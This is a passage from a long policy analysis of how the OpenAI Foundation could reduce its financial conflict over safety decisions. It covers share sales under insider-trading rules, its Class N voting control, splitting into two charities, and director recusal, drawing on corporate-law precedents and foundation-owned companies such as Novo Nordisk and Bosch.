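General Motors gave this job to the bank State Street in 2006. The plan's terms required State Street to keep the fund in GM stock unless there was a serious question whether GM could survive in the short term without bankruptcy, or no prospect of recovering much from the shares in a bankruptcy. State Street stopped buying the stock in November 2008 and sold what the plan held in the spring of 2009, weeks before GM went bankrupt. Workers sued, arguing that it should have sold earlier, and a federal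 appeals court ruled for State Street in 2015.

State Street was independent of GM's managers, but it had instructions to hold the stock in nearly all circumstances, and it did so until the stock had lost most of its value. A committee with similar instructions at OpenAI would leave the Foundation fully exposed to the share price during every safety decision before the final crisis, so its members' honesty would make no difference to the SSC.

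The pension model does help if the company buys back stock from the Foundation, because an outside fiduciary could bargain for the charity alone.

#### Pre-arranged trading plans

The SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1 in 2000 because federal appeals courts disagreed about how closely a trade had to be connected to an insider's non-public information. Under the rule, someone who sells while aware of important non-public information counts as trading on the basis of it, even if they would have sold anyway.

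Insiders abused the rule's defence for trades planned in advance. The SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022) cited studies in which insiders' trades under these plans did better than their other trades. In one sample, trades within 30 days of a plan's adoption were about 50 percent larger than trades made at least six months after it, which suggests that some insiders adopted plans when they already had inside information. Others cancelled planned sales before good news came out.

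The SEC responded by adding a cooling-off period between adopting a plan and making the first trade. It had proposed 120 days for directors and officers, but many companies and law firms objected that this was too long. Under the final rule, set out in eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, directors and officers must wait 90 days or until two business days after the company files its results for the quarter in which they adopted the plan, whichever is later, up to a maximum of 120 days. Other sellers, except the company itself, must wait 30 days.

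The Foundation is an organisation rather than a director or officer, so the 30-day period would seem to apply. But a court might treat an organisation as a director if its own people sit on the board. The SEC refused a request to exempt certain venture capital funds whose partners serve as directors, saying it was not convinced that their circumstances were unique. The Foundation is in a similar position, so it should wait the full 120 days. The longer wait would hardly matter in a sale lasting years.

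### When the Foundation knows too much to sell

Suppose the SSC learns that an unreleased model can help people attack power grids, and decides to hold the model back for six months. Investors would want to know that, so the Foundation probably could not lawfully sell shares until the news was public, unless one of the rule's defences applied. The ban covers private sales as well as sales on the stock market.

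This could happen often, because the company regularly has a new model in testing. A Foundation that decided on each sale separately might be free to trade for only a few weeks a year, and for even less time if the SSC were more diligent. Directors who wanted to sell next month would also have a reason to put off asking for alarming test results. The law covers the obvious cases, since the SEC noted that people count as aware of something if they consciously avoid knowing it or are reckless in not knowing it. But proving that a director delayed a test to sell shares would be much harder.

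Fixing the sales in advance solves most of the problem, but somebody has to adopt the plan while free of inside information. The best time is probably soon after a listing, because the company will have just published a prospectus with the important facts about its business. Banks usually restrict sales for six months after a listing, which is longer than the longest cooling-off period. If the Foundation adopted its plan in the first two months, it could start selling as soon as the restriction ended.

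The plan would then leave the Foundation little flexibility. Under the text in eCFR, changing the amount, price or timing of the sales ends the plan and starts a new one, with a new cooling-off period. A seller can generally have only one plan for open-market trades at a time, plus a successor that begins when the first is finished. A seller who hedges the shares covered by the plan also loses the defence, so the Foundation could not fix its sales in advance and later buy protection against a fall in the price of those shares.

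A separate committee offers another way to sell lawfully, because the rule contains a second defence that only organisations can use. The organisation must show that the person who made the investment decision did not know the inside information, and that it had reasonable policies to prevent illegal trading, which may include keeping that information from the people who invest. The SEC mentioned this defence when it turned down the venture capital funds.

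With a working barrier, the committee could sell even in the week that the SSC halted a model. It would not need to fix the date months earlier, so it could join a tender offer at short notice or negotiate with a buyer who wanted a large block. This flexibility is the best argument for having a committee as well as a schedule. The committee could also use both defences, with a fixed plan for routine quarterly sales and discretion over private deals in other shares.

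The second defence could fail if a director who knew about the halt could order or stop a sale, or if someone at the Foundation hinted at the halt. It also would not help much with a very large public offering, which is the fastest way to sell the shares but also the most likely to conflict with a safety decision. Such an offering requires a new prospectus, and if investors would care why the SSC was holding back a model, the company might have to disclose the reason or postpone the offering.

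### What hospitals and universities tried

Medical research offers the closest guidance on institutional conflicts, because universities and hospitals often own shares in companies whose drugs or devices they test. In 2008 the Association of American Medical Colleges and the Association of American Universities urged their members to adopt policies that separate the management of investments from the oversight of research. They also recommended a presumption that an institution should not test a product on people if it has a significant financial interest in the result. The institution could go ahead only if it had compelling reasons and put safeguards in place.

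In its 2009 report *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice*, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, recommended that governing boards set up standing committees on institutional conflicts of interest. Members would have no relevant conflicts of their own, at least one would come from outside the institution, and each committee would report publicly every year.

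Such a committee would oversee the conflict of interest rather than manage investments. At OpenAI, a small group of outsiders could compare the SSC's records with the dates of share sales and look for signs that the SSC's decisions had influenced the sales, or the reverse. The group would need information from both sides of the barrier, so its members should have no say in safety or investment decisions.

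The presumption against testing is harder to copy. A university can send a trial to another hospital that owns no shares in the drug's maker. The SSC can and should send models to outside testers, but it still has to decide what to do with the results, because no committee without a conflict of interest has the power to halt an OpenAI release on the Foundation's behalf.

Institutions were slow to follow the advice. A survey by Ehringhaus and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2008, found that only 38 percent of responding US medical schools had a policy covering the school's own financial interests. Policies on the interests of individual officials were much more common. The survey came before the 2008 guidance, but the two associations had been giving similar advice since 2001 and 2002. In 2011 the federal health department's inspector general found that fewer than half of responding research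 institutions had written policies on institutional conflicts. New federal rules on research conflicts that year still covered only individuals, although the Institute of Medicine had asked for rules on institutions too.

These figures also show only that institutions had policies, not whether any of them turned down a trial or sold its shares. Given this slow progress, OpenAI's board is unlikely to set up a strong committee just because experts think it wise.

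### A mandate to sell

A committee told to earn the best return might reasonably keep most of the shares, since independent investors could well expect OpenAI's value to keep growing after its rapid rise. Their decision would be free of the directors' conflicts, but the Foundation would still lose as much as before if the share price fell, and the SSC would know it. The committee's decision might even make this problem worse, because SSC members could feel that they were endangering an investment experts had endorsed.

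The mandate should therefore require the committee to sell, and let it decide only how. For example, it might require OpenAI stock to fall below 5 percent of the endowment by a fixed date, with a minimum reduction each year. The committee could then choose between tender offers, private buyers and the stock market, and time sales within each year to get a better price. If it could also extend the final date because it expected the shares to rise, it would again be seeking the best return.

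A committee like this would have two advantages over a sale timetable that the Foundation's board ran itself. Directors who regretted selling a rising stock could not quietly slow the sales, and nobody could reasonably suspect them of selling ahead of bad safety news. However, the directors would give up control over nearly all of the charity's wealth. They might find that hard to accept, but they would still decide how to spend the proceeds.

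The barrier that hides the portfolio from the SSC should be looser than the one that hides safety information from the committee. SSC members shouldn't know about a planned $10 billion sale, because they might be tempted to delay a halt until it is complete. But they should learn of a sale afterward, because a member who knows that the Foundation has sold 93 percent of its shares has much less reason to worry about the endowment than one who has to guess.

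## Can voting power be separated from the money?

OpenAI's structure already separates voting power from the money, since the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the company's directors through its Class N shares. But the ordinary shares help protect those directors from removal by other shareholders. Some legal scholars also think people who control a company without owning any of it tend to run it badly.

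### What the Class N shares do

The Foundation's power to appoint directors does not depend on how many ordinary shares it holds. Under the company's certificate of incorporation, which sets out the rights of each class of share, a single Class N share gives the Foundation a majority of the votes in any election of directors (Fried and Reiter, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, 2026).

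The California Attorney General's memorandum ties the Foundation's other powers to the Class N shares too. As long as the Foundation holds them, the company needs its written approval to:

- amend the company's governance guidelines
- change the company's stated mission
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that vote on directors, with exceptions for Class B common stock
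- change the certificate or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder more than other shareholders

These are all vetoes. To make the company do something, the Foundation has to appoint directors who will do it. The Safety and Security Committee's right to approve safety decisions comes from a separate contract, and the memorandum doesn't make that right depend on ordinary shares either.

Founders of technology companies often hold shares with extra votes, and some of those shares lose the extra votes if the founder's stake falls below a set fraction of the company. The memorandum sets no such minimum. A minimum would defeat this remedy, because the Foundation would have to keep its OpenAI stock to keep its control.

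Banks or large investors could still ask for a minimum before the company lists. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain wrote that the charter had not changed since the restructuring and asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract would both survive a listing. The Foundation would need the same assurance if it planned to sell its shares, and it is in a good position to get one because it can veto a charter amendment that singles out its Class N shares.

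### How the ordinary shares protect directors

Shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. Lawyers who have studied the same article of the certificate disagree about whose votes count towards the two-thirds.

Not For Private Gain describes the vote needed to remove a director as two-thirds of all shareholders' votes, and notes that the Foundation's 26 percent would make it harder for activist shareholders to remove a director the Foundation supported. Fried and Reiter describe it as two-thirds of the votes the Foundation does not hold. The table shows what share of the other shareholders' votes a removal would need under each reading if the Foundation opposed it.

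| Foundation's ordinary stake | Needed if all shares count | Needed if only the others' shares count |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 90% | 67% |
| 22.3% | 86% | 67% |
| 10% | 74% | 67% |
| 5% | 70% | 67% |
| None | 67% | 67% |

If all shares count, a sale of the Foundation's entire stake would lower the share of other shareholders' votes needed for a removal from about 90 percent to 67 percent. If only the other shareholders' votes count, the required percentage stays the same, but a sale could still make a removal easier by diluting a friendly shareholder. At the recapitalization, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of the company, which was about 36 percent of the shares outside the Foundation and enough to block a removal on its own. If the Foundation had already sold its stake to other investors, Microsoft would have had only 27 percent of the votes and would have needed allies to block a removal.

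Both calculations assume that ordinary shares vote on directors, which seems likely. The Foundation's veto over new voting shares has exceptions for Class B common stock, and those exceptions would be pointless if Class B shares had no vote on directors. OpenAI also says that all equity holders own the same type of stock, so the Foundation's ordinary shares presumably vote like everyone else's. If OpenAI lists its shares, the prospectus should settle this and the meaning of the two-thirds rule.

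Fried and Reiter think the removal power matters little, because the Foundation can immediately fill an empty seat with anyone it likes. If the company's board consists of the nine people who also sit on the Foundation's board, shareholders could remove three in a year, and the Foundation could replace all three the same day. Not For Private Gain takes the threat more seriously, because shareholders could single out directors who seem too devoted to the mission. A campaign against three directors who had supported an expensive delay would make the next three more nervous.

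But the delay would stand, because shareholders of the company can't remove anyone from the Foundation's board or its safety committee, and neither Zico Kolter nor Paul Christiano has a seat on the company's board to lose. The ordinary shares therefore add fairly little protection, raising the barrier to removal from 67 to 74 percent at best, and they are very expensive to keep. A 10 percent stake would be worth $125 billion at the November 2026 valuation, and a 10 percent fall in the share price would cost the Foundation $12.5 billion.

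In private sales, the Foundation could ask buyers to promise not to vote out a director over a safety decision, though it might have to accept a slightly lower price. It couldn't get the same promise from the thousands of people who would buy shares on a stock exchange.

If the Foundation sold all its shares, it would also lose a right to sue. Shareholders can sue the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, but in an unlisted company they need at least 2 percent of the shares. After a listing, $2 million worth of stock is enough. The Foundation could keep that much without risk to its judgment, since a 10 percent fall in the share price would cost it $200,000.

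### One charity or two

The simplest design is the sale already discussed, in which the Foundation keeps the Class N shares, sells the rest, and funds itself from the proceeds. Its main weakness is that the conflict lasts until the Foundation has sold nearly all of the other shares.

Splitting the Foundation in two would be much faster. The existing charity would keep the Class N shares, the safety committee and a fixed budget. A new charity, with different directors and no power over OpenAI, would receive the ordinary shares and make the grants. The existing charity wouldn't need to find a buyer, so its exposure to the share price would end on the day it transferred the shares. The new charity could hold or sell them as it thought best. The speed of a split is a large advantage if the hardest safety decisions are likely to come in the next two or three years.

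OpenAI's critics have asked for something close to half of this design. Public Citizen's *OpenAI Restructuring Plan Must Require Payback of Assets' Value to Independent Charity* urged that any payment for the conversion go to an independent charity instead of a remaining OpenAI nonprofit. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition also wanted an independent charity to receive OpenAI's assets. Both groups wanted to remove charitable money from OpenAI's influence, but neither appears to have proposed keeping a smaller charity with a guaranteed budget whose only role would be oversight.

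Catherine Bracy's comments to Vox Media support a split more directly. She said the people in charge would never make a decision that was bad for the company, and that the two entities "cannot live under the same roof" with the mission in control. "Never" is too strong, given Kolter's testimony that the committee had formally requested two delays. A split would address her concern only if the two charities had separate boards.

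#### Companies that already do this

Bosch, the German engineering company, has separated voting power from the money since the 1960s. A charity, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, owns about 94 percent of the capital and has no votes. A separate trust company has about 93 percent of the votes and almost none of the capital. The American clothing company Patagonia adopted a similar arrangement in 2022. A trust holds all the voting stock, about 2 percent of the company, and a nonprofit holds the other 98 percent, which carries no votes.

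These examples show that a two-part structure can work for a long time. They are less useful for judging how it would work at OpenAI because, as Fried and Reiter point out, neither company has outside investors. Bosch's voting body has also long included current and former managers. An AI company whose overseers were chosen this way would come close to supervising itself, though the arrangement may be fine for a maker of car parts.

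#### Moving the shares

The existing Foundation should transfer its ordinary shares but keep its Class N shares, because the agreements with California and Delaware depend on its control. The agreements leave it free to transfer ordinary shares, but a board that gave away more than $275 billion without consulting the two states would invite a lawsuit.

Tax law would affect both charities. If the new charity were a private foundation, the limit on voting stock and the 5 percent payout rule would both apply to it. At the November valuation, the payout would be about $14 billion a year, compared with the $1 billion that the Foundation planned to spend, so the public would benefit sooner from OpenAI's growth.

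The overseer could fail the public support test because it would have little income besides interest on its endowment, so it would need the IRS ruling on its Class N shares before the split.

A separate owner could also protect the equity better. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the federal government a 5 percent equity stake. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not said whether its contribution would come from newly issued shares or existing ones, including the Foundation's. New shares would dilute all the investors. If the Foundation gave up its own shares instead, it would lose about $62.5 billion at the November valuation, and Microsoft would lose nothing. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be on both sides of that decision. Directors of an independent charity would not have this conflict and could easily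 refuse to give up the shares.

Some of the conflict would remain after a split. The overseer's directors would know that halting a release would reduce another charity's budget for medical research, and they might hesitate to do it out of decency. But they would have no legal duty to protect that budget, and no grant programme of their own would shrink.

#### A voting trust

A voting trust alone would do little. WellPoint's largest shareholder gave its votes to a trustee and kept its financial interest, which is the reverse of what OpenAI needs.

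The votes could still be separated from the income. The new charity could keep the income from the ordinary shares and give the votes to a trustee, who would be instructed to oppose removing any director over a safety decision. If all shares count towards the two-thirds needed for removal, directors would be as hard to remove as they are now, even though the overseer no longer owned any shares. This protection would shrink as the charity sold its shares. Nobody seems to have suggested this arrangement for OpenAI.

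### The case against control without ownership

Economists and lawyers have long worried about people who control a company while owning little of it. The standard analysis comes from Lucian Bebchuk, Reinier Kraakman and George Triantis, who published a study of such companies in 2000. A simplified version of their argument needs only three quantities. Suppose that the people in control can do something that is worth *b* to them personally and costs all the shareholders together *c*. If they own a fraction *α* of the shares, they bear only *αc* of the cost. They therefore come out ahead whenever

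*b* > *αc*, or equivalently *c* < *b*/*α*.

Whoever controls the votes while holding 26 percent of the shares can gain from an action even if it costs shareholders almost four times what it brings the controller. At 13 percent the multiple is nearly eight, at 5 percent it is 20, and at 1 percent it is 100. With no shares there is no limit. The danger rises slowly at first and then very steeply as the stake shrinks, so other shareholders should worry most about the last few sales.

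In 2006 Henry Hu and Bernard Black described a related practice they called empty voting, in which investors have more votes than economic interest. Their best-known example was Perry, a hedge fund that owned shares in King Pharmaceuticals. Another drug maker, Mylan, had agreed to buy King at a high price. Perry bought almost 10 percent of Mylan so that it could vote for the purchase, and hedged away the risk of owning Mylan's stock. Its overall interest in Mylan was negative, because it would have profited if Mylan overpaid for King. A foundation that sold its OpenAI shares would have no incentive to vote for decisions that hurt OpenAI unless it bet against the company or invested in its rivals.

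In the formula, *b* is a private benefit, such as a contract for a director's other business. If *b* is instead a reduction in the risk of catastrophe, willingness to impose large costs on shareholders is the purpose of the arrangement, since a safety overseer is supposed to be indifferent to profit. But the Class N shares give the Foundation the same freedom to impose those costs in both cases.

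The theory also fits the Foundation less well than it fits a founder with special shares. A founder who wastes the company's money loses some of his own. The Foundation's directors don't own its endowment, so their personal *α* is zero, or close to it, whether or not the Foundation sells. Even today, a director who steered business towards a friend would lose none of their own money.

That reply goes too far, though. If loyalty to the charity can make directors too reluctant to halt a release, it should also make them reluctant to waste the company's money. A sale would weaken both effects. That is a good trade for safety decisions, but less clearly so for choosing a chief executive or approving an acquisition, where concern for the share price often helps.

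The company's own directors must still weigh shareholders' interests in matters other than safety, but the courts would enforce this duty only lightly. Fried and Reiter explain that a balancing decision satisfies the law if the director is informed and disinterested and at least some people of sound judgment would approve it. Directors who fail that test would not owe damages unless they had a conflict of interest.

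If the OpenAI Foundation abused its power, it would most plausibly do so to protect the company's managers. Not For Private Gain warned that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, their appointment power would mostly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cited a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering new powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid by Elon Musk. Selling the Foundation's shares would make this problem slightly worse, because a Foundation with no investment would lose no money by keeping a poor manager in place.

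The sale also would not stop potential profits from influencing the directors who sit on both boards. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Ellen Aprill on these directors: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". They would still spend much of their time helping the company make money, even if the Foundation no longer owned any of it.

### Who would pay the overseer, and who would correct it?

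An overseer needs much less money than a grant-maker. If it employed 200 people at an average annual cost of $500,000 each, including equipment and outside testing, it would spend $100 million a year. A $2.5 billion endowment earning 4 percent would cover that, and $2.5 billion is less than 1 percent of what the Foundation's equity is worth. The staff size and costs are invented, but the Foundation could spend several times as much on oversight and still need only a small part of its wealth.

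The endowment should be in place, and invested in assets other than OpenAI stock, before the two charities separate. If the new charity instead paid the overseer's expenses every year, it could cut the overseer's budget after a halt that lowered the value of the charity's shares. Relying on the free staff that the company owes the Foundation would be worse, because employees on loan from OpenAI often own shares in it and may hope for a promotion when they return.

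Money can't solve the problem of who corrects a bad overseer. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter call such directors "agents without principals", because they act on behalf of the public but the public can't replace them. Fried and Reiter argue that these guardians may do too much, hurting both investors and the mission, whereas most critics fear that they will give in to investors.

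The first example is Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to let a board of mostly self-appointed directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. A long fight with Unilever followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, against the directors' wishes.

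In the second example, OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back as chief executive within five days. All but one of the directors who had opposed him left the board. Some researchers whom the press described as especially concerned with safety later started competing companies.

The 2023 episode is relevant to a sale because OpenAI's nonprofit then had a reported stake of only about 2 percent, plus a claim on profits above a cap. Its directors were willing to take a step that could have destroyed the company, and one of them said that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. So a board with little money at stake can act against investors' wishes, but this one lost because employees and investors had their own ways to fight back. Selling the Foundation's shares would not weaken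 those people, since they would still own theirs.

It is less clear that the episode was about safety. Fried and Reiter think safety concerns were at least part of the reason for the dismissal, but Stokel-Walker reported that an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. If the review was right, the case is better evidence of how boards handle a powerful chief executive than of how they weigh danger against profit.

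Fried and Reiter acknowledge that two failures are also a small sample. They found that the same risk persisted after the 2025 restructuring, when the Foundation owned 26 percent. In their view, directors behave responsibly when people with money at stake can dismiss them, and a large endowment doesn't provide that. They are therefore objecting mostly to self-appointed guardians, and only weakly to selling the shares. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes.

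Letting investors dismiss the guardians by a two-thirds vote would fix the problem Fried and Reiter identify, but it would give the final say on safety to people who lose money from a delay. Making the overseer answerable to people with no financial interest would be better. For example, directors could serve fixed terms, and outside scientific bodies could nominate some of their successors. Publishing an explanation of each halt, with sensitive details removed, would also help outsiders notice if the overseer was stopping releases for poor reasons.

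### Foundations with more votes than capital

Denmark has the most experience with charities that control large companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, through a holding company, owns about 28 percent of the drug maker's capital but has about 77 percent of the votes, because its special shares carry ten times as many votes as the publicly traded shares. Its share of the capital is close to the OpenAI Foundation's, and both foundations can choose their companies' boards.

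The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its voting power in 2025. Novo Nordisk's shares had lost more than half their value since mid-2024 as the company lost weight-loss drug customers to Eli Lilly. The foundation wanted to replace much of the company's board, and the board wanted a more gradual change. In October the board's chair and six other independent directors announced they would leave. In November the foundation's votes guaranteed that shareholders would elect its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, to lead the board.

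The dispute shows that a foundation with a minority of the capital can win a fight with a listed company's directors. But the fight was about business performance, and the foundation had a lot of money at stake, so it doesn't show whether a foundation would do the same to make a company more cautious. It also weakens the critics' claim, reported by The Chronicle of Philanthropy, that the Danish foundation's board is fully independent. Since November 2025 the same man has chaired both the foundation and the company, as Bret Taylor does at OpenAI.

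Research on other Danish companies is more encouraging about giving control to people who can't keep the profits. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied foundation-owned companies for decades. He and Caspar Rose found in 2004 that listed companies controlled by foundations performed at least as well as other listed companies. In 2018, he and three colleagues found that foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. These companies should have done noticeably worse if the lack of a personal profit motive led to serious waste.

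Another possible explanation for those results is that founders tend to leave companies to foundations when the companies are already strong. Lower turnover among managers could reflect either patience or a reluctance to dismiss people who deserve it.

Thomsen's study with the Yale law professor Henry Hansmann is more useful for OpenAI. It measured how separate each foundation was from its company's management, using factors such as shared directors. Companies performed better when that separation was greater. OpenAI's two boards have nearly the same members, so by this measure the Foundation is too close to the company. The study covered financial performance, but a foundation too close to a company to judge its business is unlikely to judge its safety well.

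None of these foundations has held control without a financial stake. Novo Nordisk paid its foundation's holding company about 14 billion Danish kroner, or $2 billion, in dividends for 2024. Fried and Reiter argue that such foundations want much the same as other investors, because they need the company to make money for their causes. They say the same of the Hershey Trust, which has about 80 percent of the votes at the chocolate company and uses its income to run a school. Among listed AI companies, the nearest example of votes without a stake is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and can appoint four of its seven directors, but Anthropic has been listed only since November 2026.

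### What investors would make of it

Fried and Reiter consider it risky to invest in any company whose guardians can override investors but can't be dismissed by them. Weiss (2026), in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, argues more broadly that unconventional structures at AI companies may drive away the money and skilled people that responsible development needs. If that happened at OpenAI, less cautious competitors might gain.

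Bracy and Aguilar cited this risk in a July 2026 commentary in Fortune, which called on the SEC to pause OpenAI's planned listing, or attach conditions to it, until the company had fully disclosed its governance risks and what they might cost investors. Their coalition of more than 50 organisations had written to the SEC about the listing. They were especially concerned because the SEC had proposed lighter disclosure rules for highly valued companies, and OpenAI might be worth $1 trillion when it listed.

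Their coalition usually speaks for the charity's beneficiaries, but here it spoke for shareholders. The two groups' interests overlap on disclosure but not on the sale itself. An investor should fear a Foundation that can sell all its equity and still appoint the board, while someone worried about reckless AI development should welcome it.

So far the Class N shares have not deterred investors, who put $122 billion into the company in a funding round that closed five months after the restructuring, when the Foundation's powers were already public. Demand has since weakened. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the company had lowered its fundraising target after investor interest fell short. In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, and it now sought at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.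 The report does not connect the shortfall to the Foundation's control, and the Hugging Face attack or doubts about the price would explain it as well.

Investors also bought in while the Foundation still owned a large stake, so their behaviour doesn't show how they would value the company if the Foundation sold it. If news of a full sale made them value OpenAI 2 percent lower, the company would lose $25 billion at the November valuation, and the Foundation would bear between $5 billion and $6 billion of that. This is about a fifth of what the Foundation would lose from a 10 percent fall if it kept its shares.

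The delay to the listing gives the Foundation time to describe its plans in the prospectus, so new investors will know about them before they buy. Existing shareholders would have more reason to object than new investors, because they invested when the Foundation's wealth rose and fell with theirs.

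## When should directors step aside, and who would be left?

A recusal rule bars directors from discussing or voting on matters in which they have a conflict of interest. It requires no buyers for the shares and no consent from investors, so the OpenAI Foundation's board could adopt one at its next meeting. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so a strict rule would often leave only two people to decide.

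Nobody appears to have proposed a general recusal rule for OpenAI. Not For Private Gain came closest in September 2026, when it asked the company to report how directors manage their two roles, when those roles had conflicted, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, which may already require directors to recuse themselves in some cases.

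### Who sits where

OpenAI does not appear to have published a current list of the Safety and Security Committee's members. OpenAI (2024) created the committee with four directors, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. Paul Nakasone joined that June and Zico Kolter a little later. Altman and Bret Taylor left in September 2024, when Kolter became chair, and Paul Christiano joined two years later. If nobody else has left, the committee has five members, three of whom sit on the company's board.

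The business ties in the table come from Not For Private Gain's list and from the *OpenAI Report Card*, which drew on evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit.

| Foundation director | Company's board | SSC | Reported ties to OpenAI's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chair | Apparently not | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Member | Apparently not | Over $2 billion in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI |
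| Adam D'Angelo | Member | Probably | Runs Quora, a major customer; owns shares in the chip supplier Cerebras |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Member | Apparently not | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
| David Vélez | Member | Apparently not | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Member | Apparently not | Runs BNY, a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Member | Apparently not | None listed |
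| Paul Nakasone | Member | Probably | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | Member | Probably | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | Observer | Chair | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | Observer | Member | None listed; OpenAI employee until 2021 |

According to the report card, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after its agreement with California, at a time when Altman and D'Angelo both held Cerebras shares. A chip supplier earns more when OpenAI trains and runs larger models, so a safety committee member who owns its shares has a small personal reason to favour growth.

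Leaving a board can end a director's duty to a company without ending their financial interest in it. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* reported that Altman left the board of Helion, a fusion energy company, in March 2026 because Helion and OpenAI were looking to work together. He kept a stake in Helion worth about $1.7 billion.

OpenAI does not appear to have published which directors own shares in OpenAI itself. If OpenAI goes public, its prospectus will have to disclose those holdings.

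### What the law asks of a director with two boards

The leading Delaware case is *Weinberger v. UOP*, from 1983. Signal owned 50.5 percent of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two men who sat on both boards used UOP's information to write a study for Signal. The study concluded that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment. UOP's outside directors never saw it, and UOP's board accepted $21. The Delaware Supreme Court held that someone who serves two companies owes each an undiluted duty. It added that the result could have been entirely different if UOP's outside directors had bargained through an independent committee.

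At OpenAI, the Foundation is in Signal's position and the company is in UOP's. The case therefore protects the company's outside investors from the Foundation at least as much as it protects the charity. If the Foundation's board privately decided on the lowest price it would accept for its warrant, a director on both boards would have a duty to the Foundation to keep that figure secret and a duty to the company to disclose it, because it would help the company bargain.

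Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, which the legislature rewrote in March 2025, sets out how to protect a deal from legal challenge when directors have a conflict of interest. Directors with no interest in the deal can approve it once they know the important facts. Otherwise, disinterested shareholders can approve it, or a court can find it fair. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal. These rules give boards a good reason to have conflicted directors step aside, though the section doesn't require it.

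Both rules apply to the Foundation. Delaware extends most of its corporation law, including section 144, to nonprofits without shareholders. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the state's Supreme Court judged the directors of an incorporated family foundation by corporate law instead of the stricter law of trusts. But the Foundation has no shareholders to approve a conflicted deal, so it must rely on approval by disinterested directors or on proof that the terms are fair.

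### Can two directors act?

Two directors can't act as the Foundation's board under Delaware's ordinary rules. A quorum is a majority of the directors, which is six of 11. The bylaws can reduce it to a third, which is four. A nonprofit's certificate of incorporation can set it lower, but the Foundation would need to have such a clause or add one.

Having the other nine directors attend but abstain wouldn't solve the problem. Section 144 lets conflicted directors count towards a quorum, but a board normally acts by a majority of the directors present. With all 11 present, a motion would need six votes, and only two directors would be voting.

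A committee works better. Delaware law lets a board give a committee of one or more directors all of its powers except a few, such as changing the bylaws. The nine directors could vote in advance to give Kolter and Christiano full authority over a class of decisions. Both would normally have to attend and agree.

The Foundation has exactly the two directors that section 144 requires for a committee. If it wanted to pay Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, to look for faults in OpenAI's models, Kolter would also have to withdraw because he co-founded Gray Swan. That would leave only Christiano, and the Foundation could no longer use the committee route.

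### A draft rule

A workable rule for the Foundation could have five parts.

1. A director withdraws if the company is on the other side of a decision, or would clearly gain or lose from it, and the director sits on the company's board or works for it.
2. A director also withdraws if the decision would affect the director's own investments, a close relative's, or a business that the director runs.
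3. A director who withdraws gets no papers on the matter, leaves the meeting and doesn't lobby the others. Before leaving, the director may answer their questions on the record.
4. The Foundation-only directors decide who must withdraw. They also choose new Foundation-only directors.
5. The Foundation publishes a yearly list of withdrawals and the reasons for them.

Without the fourth part, the nine could use their majority to choose who rules on their conflicts. But that part gives two people a great deal of power, which is a good reason to want more than two.

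#### Halting a release

The mission-only rule weakens the legal case for recusal here. It already requires the company's directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety matters, so a director who sits on both boards formally has nearly the same duty on each.

The practical case for stepping aside is better, because D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman may have spent months as company directors discussing the launch they are now supposed to judge, and shareholders can vote them off the company's board. Under the draft rule they would withdraw, leaving Kolter and Christiano on the committee. A committee of five normally needs three members for a quorum, but the Foundation's board could lower that to two.

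If Kolter and Christiano disagreed, the committee could not act. The effect would depend on the committee's contract with the company, which OpenAI has not published. A tie would block a release if the company needs the committee's approval, but would allow it if the committee has to order a halt. The rule should require the company to hold the model after a tie.

A milder version would let the three company directors vote for a halt but not against one. Their seats on the company's board give them little reason to favour delay, so a conflict of interest is unlikely to explain a vote for caution. They could still share what they know during the discussion, but they could also persuade the other two directors against a halt.

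#### Selling a block of shares

The company has a strong interest in when its largest shareholders sell, especially around a listing, so the nine would withdraw from this decision too. Kolter and Christiano would then have to approve the sale, but both sit on the safety committee and may often have too much inside information to sell lawfully.

Recusal therefore leaves no director who can safely make the decision. The independent committee discussed earlier would solve this.

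#### A contract between the Foundation and the company

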